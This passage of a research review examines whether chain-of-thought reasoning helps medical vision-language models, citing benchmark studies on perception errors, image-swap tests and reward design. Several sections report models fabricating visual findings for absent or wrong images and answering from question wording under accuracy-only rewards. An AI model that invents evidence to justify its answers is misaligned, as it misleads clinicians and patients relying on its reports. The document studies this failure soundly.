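Better reasoning couldn't make up the difference. Even if the first model were always right after a hit, its overall accuracy would be only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%.

This applies to direct answering too, so writing out the steps does harm only if a miss lowers accuracy more with a chain than without one. Suppose direct answering is right 75% of the time after a hit and 50% after a miss, a smaller drop than the chain's because the model hasn't already described the wrong place. If the model finds the region with probability 0.6, direct answering is right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for the chain. At 0.9, direct answering is right 72.5% of the time and the chain 75%. The two are equal at 0.8. If Wu and colleagues are right, writing out the steps should therefore help models that find the region reliably and hurt those that often miss it.

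### Chain of thought against direct answering

Wu and colleagues compared the two ways of answering in seven models, changing only the prompt. Lingshu and Hulu-Med are medical models, and the rest are general. They used five medical benchmarks: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PMC-VQA, PathVQA (mostly microscope images of tissue) and OmniMedVQA (many types of medical image).

| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Difference |
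|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Grok-4-fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

These are averages over the five benchmarks. Direct answering was more accurate in 34 of the 35 individual comparisons. The exception was InternVL3-8B on PathVQA, where chain of thought led by less than a tenth of a point. By contrast, chain of thought improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy on each of five general benchmarks.

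The pattern is consistent, but the two prompts also differ in the answer format they specify. One is "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The other is an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. On an open question, the first prompt encourages a short answer like those in an answer key, while step-by-step reasoning may end in a longer phrase that means the same thing but doesn't match the key. Wu and colleagues followed the evaluation set-up of Hulu-Med's developers and don't describe how it handles such cases. They also don't mention whether they turned off Gemini-3-Flash's ability to do hidden reasoning before it answers.

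A mismatch with the answer key may explain some of Hulu-Med's drop in scores. With the chain, its score fell 24.1 points on SLAKE and 23.3 on PathVQA, which both include open questions, but only 4.9 on OmniMedVQA, where the model picks from a list. Yet Lingshu shows the opposite pattern, losing 18.7 points on OmniMedVQA and 3.6 on PathVQA, so a mismatch can't explain every drop.

The two medical models lost the most, perhaps because developers often fine-tune such models on short answers, which gives them little practice at writing out their reasoning before they answer. If so, their results are weak evidence about models trained on staged dialogues. In the FundusGround experiments, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma became more accurate after they were trained to write the lesion evidence before the answer. But such practice doesn't always help. *Med-R1* (2025) describes a medical model trained through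 reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. A version trained to answer without written thinking did better on both familiar and new types of image.

Sammani and colleagues handled the format problem more carefully. When they couldn't extract an answer from a chain of thought, they gave the model back its reasoning and asked only for the answer. Chain of thought still lowered the scores of six out of seven Qwen models on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding in photographs. It raised the scores of all seven on WeMath, which has maths problems with images. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, fell from 77.3% to 74.6% on RealWorldQA and rose from 66.0% to 79.4% on WeMath. The harm seems to come with questions that mostly test perception, whether or not the image is medical. It was smaller in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but didn't disappear.

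### Blurred and missing images

Next, Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on increasingly blurred OmniMedVQA images, with and without a chain of thought. As the blur increased, accuracy fell sharply with a chain of thought and more slowly with direct answering. Removing the image or replacing it with a black rectangle also reduced accuracy more with a chain of thought than with direct answering.

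Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that chains are more sensitive to perception errors. They discount the stability of direct answering as "pseudo-robustness", because a model that still scores well without an image is probably getting its answers from the wording.

In a counterfactual image test like this one, however, a bigger loss of accuracy can also mean that the answer depends more on the image. A model that ignored the image would lose no accuracy when the image was removed. On that reading, the written reasoning tied the answer more closely to the image, as supporters of staged dialogue hope, even though it made the answer less accurate when the image was clear. The experiment can't distinguish reasoning that uses the image more from reasoning that handles bad visual information worse.

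Another, more mundane explanation for the gap is that refusals are scored as wrong answers. A model that reasons step by step about a black rectangle may conclude that it can't answer, which is sensible but would be marked wrong, while a model told to reply in one word will guess and sometimes be right. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies*, saw similar behaviour in QVQ-72B, a model built for long reasoning. On OmniMedVQA, it sometimes wrote that it couldn't see the image, or replied "none of the above" instead of choosing one of the options. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show how much of the gap they account for.

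### Giving the model the evidence

If chains are less accurate because of poor perception, supplying the visual evidence should close the gap. Wu and colleagues tested this on SLAKE, their only benchmark with bounding boxes. They added the coordinates of the relevant region, a stronger model's description of the image, or both to the prompt.

| Model | Way of answering | No help | With description | With box and description |
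|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct | 71.91% | 82.00% | 84.35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Chain | 66.16% | 81.24% | 84.45% |
| InternVL3-8B | Direct | 73.99% | 82.00% | 85.11% |
| InternVL3-8B | Chain | 68.71% | 80.02% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B | Direct | 82.00% | 82.37% | 85.57% |
| Lingshu-7B | Chain | 75.77% | 78.51% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Direct | 87.37% | 87.56% | 88.50% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Chain | 63.24% | 71.82% | 77.85% |

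The box alone cut the chain's deficit from 5.3 points to 2.6 for InternVL3 and from 6.2 to 1.3 for Lingshu. With both kinds of help, the chains gained more than direct answering in all four models. Their lower starting point explains only part of this, since errors fell by 41% for Lingshu's chains and by 20% for its direct answers.

Wu and colleagues say that the combined help reverses the order in three of the models, but the chains lead by only 0.10, 0.18 and 0.20 points. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,061 cases for the English version of SLAKE, and on a test of that size these leads amount to one or two questions. The chains caught up, but writing out the reasoning added almost nothing once the models had the evidence.

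All this help came from outside the model. Wu and colleagues took their boxes from the benchmark, and *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used boxes from experts to train models. A model in a clinic would have to find the region itself. A box can also reveal more than where to look. If a question asks which lung is abnormal, the coordinates reveal which one, and the presence of a box suggests that there is something to find.

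The descriptions are a bigger problem, because questions in medical benchmarks are often about which organ an image shows or whether it looks healthy, and a good description would probably include both. With the description added, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 both scored exactly 82.00% when answering directly, and Lingshu scored 82.37%. One might expect such similar scores if all three were copying answers from the same text. Giving the models the description without the image would test whether they were.

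Wu and colleagues also found that wrong boxes and descriptions severely lowered the accuracy of chains. Models evidently use the text in their prompt, whether or not it's true. But that doesn't show that their own mistaken descriptions cause the loss when they're given no boxes or descriptions. To test that, researchers would need to check each description the model wrote, then see whether the chain beats direct answering when the description is right and loses when it's wrong.

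Yao and colleagues come closer by comparing findings written by experts with findings written by the models. Their benchmark, MedThinkVQA, has 720 test cases from a radiology teaching database, each with a short clinical history, several images and five possible diagnoses. Adding an expert's summary of the images raised the accuracy of four models by 41.5 to 50.5 points, nearly doubling GPT-5's score. When the models used findings they had written themselves, all four did worse than with no findings at all. GPT-5 lost between 7.0 and 9.5 points, depending on what it wrote.

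The gain from the experts' summaries probably overstates how much perception limits diagnosis, because the radiologists presumably knew the final diagnosis when they wrote them, just as GPT-4o did when it wrote the descriptions in FundusGen. The loss from self-written findings doesn't have this problem, and it's some of the best evidence that putting a misreading into words makes the diagnosis worse. Yao and colleagues note that the extra text may also draw attention away from the images, which could cause some of the loss even when the text is right.

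Two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44. About 77% of those 44 involved misreading an image, and most of the others involved faulty reasoning.

### Missing a finding or misdescribing it

A "perception" failure here can mean either that the vision network did not encode a lesion, in which case no prompt can recover it, or that the model encoded the lesion but failed to describe it.

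Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, found signs of the second failure. They recorded a model's internal values at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the correct option from them, leaving the model unchanged. Averaged over closed questions from PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-8B got 68.3% right when prompted, while the classifier got 81.9% using the model's internal values. For Gemma-4B, a small general model from Google, the figures were 57.1% and 79.5%.

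Much of what the models need to answer correctly may therefore be present before they start writing. However, the comparison favours the classifier, which learned from up to 1,000 labelled examples while the prompted model had none. The classifier could also have learned which answers usually go with which questions, which requires no image. Still, if even half of the difference is real, a model could improve through training to describe what it has already encoded, as well as through better vision. A staged dialogue gives it practice at this kind of description.

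Other work suggests that perception is the limit. *RadSight* (2026) reports that training focused on perception improved a radiology model's medical reasoning by 5.77 points on DeepTumorVQA, a benchmark of CT scans. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 improved most on reasoning-heavy tasks but still did poorly on mammograms, where a diagnosis can depend on tiny specks of calcium or the spiky edge of a mass.

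A model can also avoid relying on a single description. In *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model describe each image several times and a language model combine the descriptions into a diagnosis. Accuracy rose across radiology, eye images and tissue slides. This should work well when the mistakes are random, but more descriptions won't help if the model overlooks the same small lesion every time.

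### Newer models often gain from reasoning

Many recent models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and some let the user switch this "thinking" off. Yao and colleagues compared the two modes on MedThinkVQA and found that thinking usually added 5 to 7 points. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 49.9% to 54.9%, the smaller GPT-5-mini's from 33.2% to 39.7%, and the smallest model, GPT-5-nano's, from 24.4% to 30.8%. These gains probably don't come from hints in the wording alone, because Yao and colleagues removed the questions that four text-only models all got right.

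Thinking helped GPT-5 more as the researchers revealed more of the images, by up to 8.1 points, so chains of thought don't always hurt medical diagnosis. But thinking made answers substantially worse in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that reads images poorly. Both results fit well with the argument that perception is the limit.

GPT-5-nano's results are harder to explain. Without thinking, it scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing, so its perception must be weak for these cases, and writing out its reasoning should have hurt it. Instead it gained 6.4 points, more than GPT-5.2 did. Yet it also lost 3 to 6 points when it wrote down its findings first and then relied on them. Perhaps the model can reconsider what it has seen when it reasons freely, while a finished summary keeps its mistakes in place. Staged dialogues are more like the finished summary, since each turn passes its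 errors on to the next.

Oh and colleagues also found that the benefit of allowing longer reasoning depends on the question. It did nothing for most vision-language models on OmniMedVQA, whose questions are short and simple. It helped somewhat on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level exam questions with images, especially in models with 27 billion parameters or more. Some of that gain may come from clues in the question text, which can lead to the answer without much use of the image. Oh and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, not with direct answering.

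In *Think More or Look Again?*, Khoramfar, Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of longer reasoning and additional images, using brain scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma (a cancer that starts in the brain) and half had tumours that had spread there from elsewhere. Each patient had T2 scans, which show swelling well, and T1 scans taken after an injection of contrast dye. When the researchers added the word "Wait" after a model's reasoning and let it continue, accuracy fell in every condition. Qwen3.5-9B, given the contrast scans followed by the T2 scans, dropped from 64.4% to 43.3%, correcting 23 wrong diagnoses but abandoning 42 right ones.

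"Wait" hints that the first answer was wrong, so part of this may be the model following the hint. But adding new images at the same point had a very different effect. Qwen got 75.6% right when it reasoned about the T2 scans first and then received the contrast scans with "Wait", and 76.7% when it received them without the word. It got only 58.9% right when it had both sets from the start, in the same order. Starting with the contrast scans instead brought no gain.

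Built-in thinking had mixed results on the same patients. With both sets of scans available from the start and the T2 scans first, Qwen used about twenty times as many tokens when thinking, but its accuracy stayed at 58.9%. In InternVL3.5-8B, thinking raised accuracy from 54.4% to 65.6%, or ten more patients diagnosed correctly. The two models are about the same size, so size alone doesn't predict whether thinking helps.

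On very hard cases, more reasoning may not improve accuracy. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested GPT-5 on 50 difficult scans and X-rays. GPT-5 scored 25% at low and medium reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, which took more than six times as long as low effort. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer Google model on the same cases. The newer model scored 51% in the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with high thinking, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists.

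In one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 wavered between other bowel diseases and didn't reliably find the appendix. Gemini 3.0 Pro found it, described the swelling and made the right diagnosis. A single case can't show that better perception caused the improvement, but Wu and colleagues would predict this kind of difference.

The second version of the test has 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the best models came close to the radiologists in raw accuracy, while open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and medical models were far behind. Most of the detailed experiments on how reasoning chains go wrong used small open-weight models, so the losses they found may be larger than those in the leading models.

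## The case that written steps can justify an answer reached without the image

A model that mistakes a blot haemorrhage for a microaneurysm is still using the photograph, but some researchers suspect that medical models often answer without using it. In their view, a model picks an answer from the wording of the question and how common each disease is, then writes the findings that usually go with that answer.

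Suppose most of the diseased eyes in the training data had moderate retinopathy. The model could guess "moderate" from the question alone, then add the usual haemorrhages and exudates. It would write the answer *A* and the description *D* with probability

p(*A* | *Q*) × p(*D* | *Q*, *A*)

which doesn't contain the image *V* at all. By the rules of probability, this equals p(*D* | *Q*) × p(*A* | *Q*, *D*), so the model could just as well write the guessed findings first, and the order of a staged dialogue is no protection.

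### Descriptions of missing images

Models will write findings even when there is no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several other models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions that benchmark testers often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

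They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose scans, skin photographs and heart tracings that did not exist, 200 times for each type. Some replies were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall more of them named a disease, often a heart attack or melanoma. Presumably this is because people who ask about a medical image are usually asking about a disease.

Models can also score well without seeing the images. On six benchmarks, three of them medical, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when they had no images. That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random.

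The figures for MedXpertQA are easier to interpret because each question has five options, so guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 65.5% with them, so the text accounts for about half of its lead over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro got 38% without the images and 77.8% with them, so the text accounts for about a third of its lead. Some of this use of the text is legitimate, since many of the questions include the patient's history, which a doctor would use too.

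When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They think the model uses subtler patterns in the text when the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing. The warning may also make its answers more cautious. Either way, a text-only control that tells the model the image is missing could underestimate how much the model can infer from the wording.

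Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists hadn't practised on over half a million questions from the same source, so the comparison is better evidence about the benchmark than about radiologists. Some of the model's explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. Because the model had no image, its right answers and convincing explanations couldn't have come from one.

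Even experts may not be able to tell which questions can be answered without the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without it. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response.

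Some of the clues were in the wrong options. When the researchers replaced all four with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20.0%. They also read samples of the models' reasoning and found correct answers supported by features that weren't in the image.

### What a reward for right answers leaves out

Asadi and colleagues suspect training is the cause, because a model gains little from the image when the text already makes the right next word likely. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits how researchers commonly train medical models to reason.

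Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLThinker*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL to reason before it answers. For each question, the model writes eight responses. A response earns a reward *r* of +1 if it has the required format and the right final answer, and −1 otherwise. The training method then compares each response with the whole group:

advantage of response *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

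Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the right grade is "moderate" and six of the eight responses give it, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right response has an advantage of 0.5/0.87, or about 0.58. All six get this advantage, even though three might describe haemorrhages that are in the photograph and the other three might describe exudates that aren't.

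This reward permits invented findings but doesn't favour them. If responses that use the image are right more often, they will earn more reward over many questions, and the model should learn to use the image. The incentive is weak, though, when the model interprets images poorly or the question's wording gives away the answer. Huang and colleagues filtered their training questions by difficulty, not by whether the answer required the image.

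Huang and colleagues also trained a version on medical questions without images. On six benchmarks of questions about images, it averaged 54.9%, compared with 53.7% for the version trained with images and 53.5% for the original model. They suspect that the version trained with images scored lower because of the quality of its image questions, which GPT-3.5 had generated from published figures and captions. A model can therefore improve on these benchmarks without further training on images. The higher score doesn't prove that the text-only version ignores images, though, because its training may have improved its medical knowledge.

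Such rewards are common in medical VQA, according to *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026). For example, the reward in *OpenMedReason* (2026) has one part for the format and another for matching the reference answer exactly, but it doesn't score whether the reasoning fits the image. Checking the steps doesn't always solve the problem. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the model tended to write identical findings for different regions unless the reward checked boxes and findings together.

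### Three models with right, blank and wrong images

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether this kind of training makes models depend less on the image. They compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the two versions that Huang and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, one on text-only questions and one on questions with images. They took 100 questions from each of PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Each model answered every question once with the real image, once with a plain grey image and once with a random image from the same benchmark (the shuffled condition).

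They used three main measures:

- The visual reliance score is the accuracy with real images minus the accuracy with shuffled ones. The right answer is always the one for the original image.
- Image sensitivity is the share of questions for which the model's answer changes when the shuffled image replaces the real one, whether or not either answer is right.
- The hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of responses that make a visual claim and also give the same answer for both images. A visual claim is a statement that uses words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" and adds something that wasn't in the question.

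| | Original model | Trained on text only | Trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real images | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance score | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Responses with a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | 38% | 40% | 43% |

Training on images and text raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but the model's answers changed less often when the image changed. Among its responses with a visual claim, 60.9% kept the same answer, compared with 54.5% for the original model. Zafar and colleagues conclude that rewarding only accuracy can improve benchmark scores while making answers depend less on the image.

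In one of their examples, both trained models were given an abdominal CT scan and asked "Is the liver normal?" Both answered yes. The researchers then replaced the scan with a chest X-ray, which shows at most the top of the liver as a shadow under the diaphragm. The model trained only on text wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't give a detailed view of the liver, then added that "the liver appears to be within its normal size and shape" and again concluded that it was normal. The image evidently affected the text, since the model identified it as a chest X-ray, but the answer and the reassuring description stayed the same.

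The model trained on images and text did better here. It wrote that a chest X-ray was the wrong type of image and that it couldn't definitively call the liver normal. But this model has the lowest image sensitivity of the three, so the example shows that invented findings happen but doesn't show which training causes more of them.

The accuracy gain is also uncertain. It amounts to nine more right answers on 400 questions, and *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, a follow-up by the same three researchers and two others, found that it wasn't statistically significant. Huang and colleagues had tested the same models on the full benchmarks, and the average score on these four fell from 62.3% to 60.6% after training on images and text. This training may not improve accuracy on these benchmarks overall.

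The drop in image sensitivity is better supported. It is 34 questions, or 8.5 points before rounding, and treating the two models' answers as separate samples gives a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Results for single benchmarks are much less certain because each rests on only 100 questions. On PathVQA, the model trained only on text scored 56% with the real images and 65% with the wrong ones. Zafar and colleagues take this as a sign that relevant visual information disrupted the model's shortcuts. But the 95% confidence interval for this visual reliance score of −9 points runs from −21 to +5, so the model may not do better with the wrong images.

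### When an unchanged answer is right

The bigger problem is that an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the image. Suppose the question is "Is there a fracture?" and half of the images in the benchmark show one. If the real image shows a fracture, a perfect reader answers "yes". About half of randomly chosen replacements also show a fracture, so the reader should answer "yes" to those too, even though its answer depends entirely on the image.

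If the share of images with a fracture is *q*, the perfect reader keeps its answer with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This is 0.5 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.68 when *q* is 0.8. With four equally common answers, it would be 0.25. The benchmarks mix these types of question, so it's hard to name a correct level of image sensitivity, but it's below 100%.

Here is how three imaginary readers would score on balanced yes-or-no questions if they made a visual claim every time:

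| Reader | Accuracy | Visual reliance score | Image sensitivity | Hallucinated visual reasoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 50 points | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 0 points | 0% | 100% |

Image sensitivity doesn't distinguish the perfect reader from the coin. The perfect reader also has a higher hallucinated visual reasoning rate than any of the three real models, though everything it writes is true. Despite its name, this rate is calculated without comparing the visual claims with the image. Zafar and colleagues write that 60.2% of the model's answers "ignore image content entirely", but that figure includes every answer that stayed the same, even those that should have stayed the same.

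The visual reliance score separates the perfect reader from the other two, and the real models score 10 to 13 points, far below 50. But a low score can come from poor perception as well as from ignoring the image.

On VQA-RAD, training on images and text lowered image sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised the visual reliance score from 9 to 17 points. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as the model relying on better text shortcuts. If each question had two possible answers, however, every answer that changed when the shuffled image replaced the real one would go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Image sensitivity would be the sum of these two kinds of change, and the visual reliance score would be the difference between them. The real image would then have helped the original model on 26% of questions and hurt it on 17%. After training, it would have helped on 23% and hurt on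 only 6%. The model therefore seems more likely to have learned to use images better than to have stopped using them.

The PMC-VQA results support Zafar and colleagues' conclusion more strongly, and they don't depend on counting unchanged answers. The original model scored 50% with the real images and 25% with the wrong ones, and guessing among four options would also give 25%. After training on images and text, the model scored 57% with the real images and 44% with the wrong ones. Its training questions came from the same dataset, so it had probably learned which answers tend to be right whatever the image shows. That could also explain most of its 7-point improvement with the real images.

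*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* also tests models without an image. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the model trained on images and text scored 54.8% without an image, only four points less than with the right one. The original model scored 34.5% without an image. But the two scores were much closer with a grey rectangle, at 46.3% and 43.5%, so part of the larger gap may come from how each model handles a prompt with no image.

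The follow-up gives the same accuracy figures for the shuffled condition but describes it as cutting each image into small patches and rearranging them. The liver example fits the original description, in which each image is replaced with a whole image from another patient. If the images were scrambled instead, a perfect reader might find no useful information in them, and the calculation for random replacements wouldn't apply.

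Choosing replacement images by what they show avoids much of this trouble. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) swapped in X-rays with either the same or the opposite label for the finding being tested, so they could tell when an answer should change. The follow-up by Zafar's team uses a related idea in training, rewarding a model for changing its answer when a similar image has a different right answer.

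### How radiologists rate the reasoning

Experts can compare a model's written findings with the image directly, which none of these measures do. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, showed seven models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images between December 2024 and March 2025. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 and Vision AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Perplexity AI, LLaVA-1.6 and the biomedical model LLaVA-Med-v1.5. Each model diagnosed every image twice, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms added.

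Two radiologists judged whether the findings were plausible for the model's diagnosis, regardless of whether they were in the image. The paper reports that 70.2% were plausible, although its counts for the individual models work out to 79.6% overall. The radiologists also checked the findings against the images and found fabricated ones in 74.4% of all responses.

ChatGPT-4o's findings often suited its diagnosis even when its response misdescribed the image. The findings suited the diagnosis in 169 of 180 cases. Even with the patient's details, which reduced errors, 110 of the 180 responses contained an invented finding or misidentified the body part or type of scan. At least 99 responses therefore contained such an error even though their findings suited the diagnosis. With the same details, ChatGPT-4o got only 59 diagnoses right.

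Adding the patient's details to the prompt raised accuracy across the seven models from 10.6% to 24.0%, and the models often cited symptoms rather than image features as the reason for a diagnosis. But the researchers asked for the diagnosis first and then for the finding that led to it, which could lead a model to justify its answer after the fact. In a staged dialogue, the model would have to commit to its findings before giving a diagnosis, and these ratings don't show whether that would make the findings more accurate.

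Later models got better ratings. In April and May 2025, Hirano, Miki and colleagues tested eight models on Japan's radiology board examination (*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, 2025). Two radiologists, who didn't know which model had written what, rated responses from four of the models from 1 to 5 for overall quality, including image interpretation. The two radiologists' median ratings were 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 and 4.5 for o3, 3 and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2 and 2 for GPT-4 Turbo.

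Yet o3 got 67% of the examination questions right without the images and 72% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more with the images, from 59% to 70%. A high rating for o3's reasoning therefore doesn't mean that the image was necessary for the answer, though the reasoning may still have described the image correctly. In one brain tumour case, both models' reasoning included the small calcification and the lack of strong contrast enhancement that pointed to the right diagnosis, and both radiologists gave it full marks.

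The most recent ratings are better still. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese assistants Doubao and Yuanbao in December 2025 and January 2026, and Llama 4 Maverick in September 2026. Two radiologists read the models' reasoning on 198 questions with images and found that it correctly identified the abnormality in 88.4% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 76.8% for GPT-5.2 and 68.2% for Yuanbao, the lowest of the five.

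This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the findings are mostly invented. In all five models, however, the share of correctly identified abnormalities was within six points of the share of right answers. Finding the abnormality may have led to the right answer, but the questions were multiple-choice, so a model could also have picked the right option from the wording and easily written a finding to match. Testing the same questions without the images would have shown how often models could answer correctly from the wording alone.

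## Does the diagnosis change when the evidence in the image changes?

A radiologist who checks a model's description against an image can't tell whether the model needed the image to reach its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the image. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and dataset on closed-ended medical questions. The models got 76.2% right with the real image and between 54% and 56% with no image, a black image or a random one. Without the real image, they gave the same answer as with it 57% to 62% of the time.

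That sounds as if the image hardly matters, but two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers also agree quite often. The models said "yes" 48.7% of the time with the real image and 30.4% of the time with the black one. By chance alone, the answers would match in about

0.487 × 0.304 + 0.513 × 0.696 ≈ 0.51

or 51% of cases, and more if some models nearly always gave the same answer. So the models' answers did depend heavily on the image. Their confidence didn't reflect this, since it averaged 0.90 with a random image and 0.87 with the real one.

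Random replacements also leave it unclear whether the answer ought to change, a problem that Lotfinia and colleagues avoided by choosing theirs by label.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues assembled 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Of these, 1,400 ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present, and the right answer is "yes" for 650 of them. Another 452 ask the same about X-rays on which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, so the right answer is always "yes". The remaining 696 quote a sentence from a report and ask whether it describes the X-ray accurately.

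The researchers tested eight systems with downloadable weights. Five take an image and a question: the general models Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, and the medical models MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two language models, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, served as text-only controls. The eighth system is a set of simple classifiers, one per finding, that use image features from a network called RAD-DINO and never receive the question's wording.

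The tests changed the image but kept the question the same. A same-label swap replaces an X-ray showing pneumonia with another patient's X-ray that also shows pneumonia, so the answer should stay the same. An opposite-label swap uses a new X-ray without pneumonia, so the answer should change. Other tests blacked out part of the X-ray, removed the whole image, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

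Two rates describe what happens to the answers that were right at first:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after an opposite-label swap.

Despite its name, a high UAR isn't a fault. A perfect reader would score 100% on both rates. A model that answers from the wording alone would score 100% on UAR and 0% on OFR, and a coin would score 50% on both. The swap specificity premium (SSP) combines the two:

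SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

The part in brackets is the share of answers that changed even though the label didn't. For Qwen3-VL-32B, this gives 48.4 − (100 − 74.3) = 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points. The perfect reader would get 100 points, while the coin and the model that uses only the wording would both get 0.

### Three kinds of behaviour

| System | Accuracy | UAR | OFR | SSP | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
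| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |
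| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |

RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present. The text-only controls do not use the image by design, but LLaVA-Med-7B received every X-ray and still answered "yes" each time it gave an answer. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed, so the image affected its answers, but the changes did not follow the finding. The other four systems' answers followed the label to some extent. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second hospital.

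The four systems that use the image kept about half of their right answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. Misreading the X-rays could produce this result, so it doesn't show that half of those answers came from the wording. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 90% of X-rays that show a finding and 70% of those that don't. Given 100 of each, it gets 90 + 30 = 120 right.

After a same-label swap, the diagnosis stays the same in 81 of the 90 cases (90%) and 9 of the 30 (30%). That is 90 of 120 cases, so the UAR is 75%. After an opposite-label swap, the diagnosis changes in 27 of the 90 (30%) and 27 of the 30 (90%), or 54 of 120, so the OFR is 45%. The SSP is 20 points, and all three figures are close to Qwen's.

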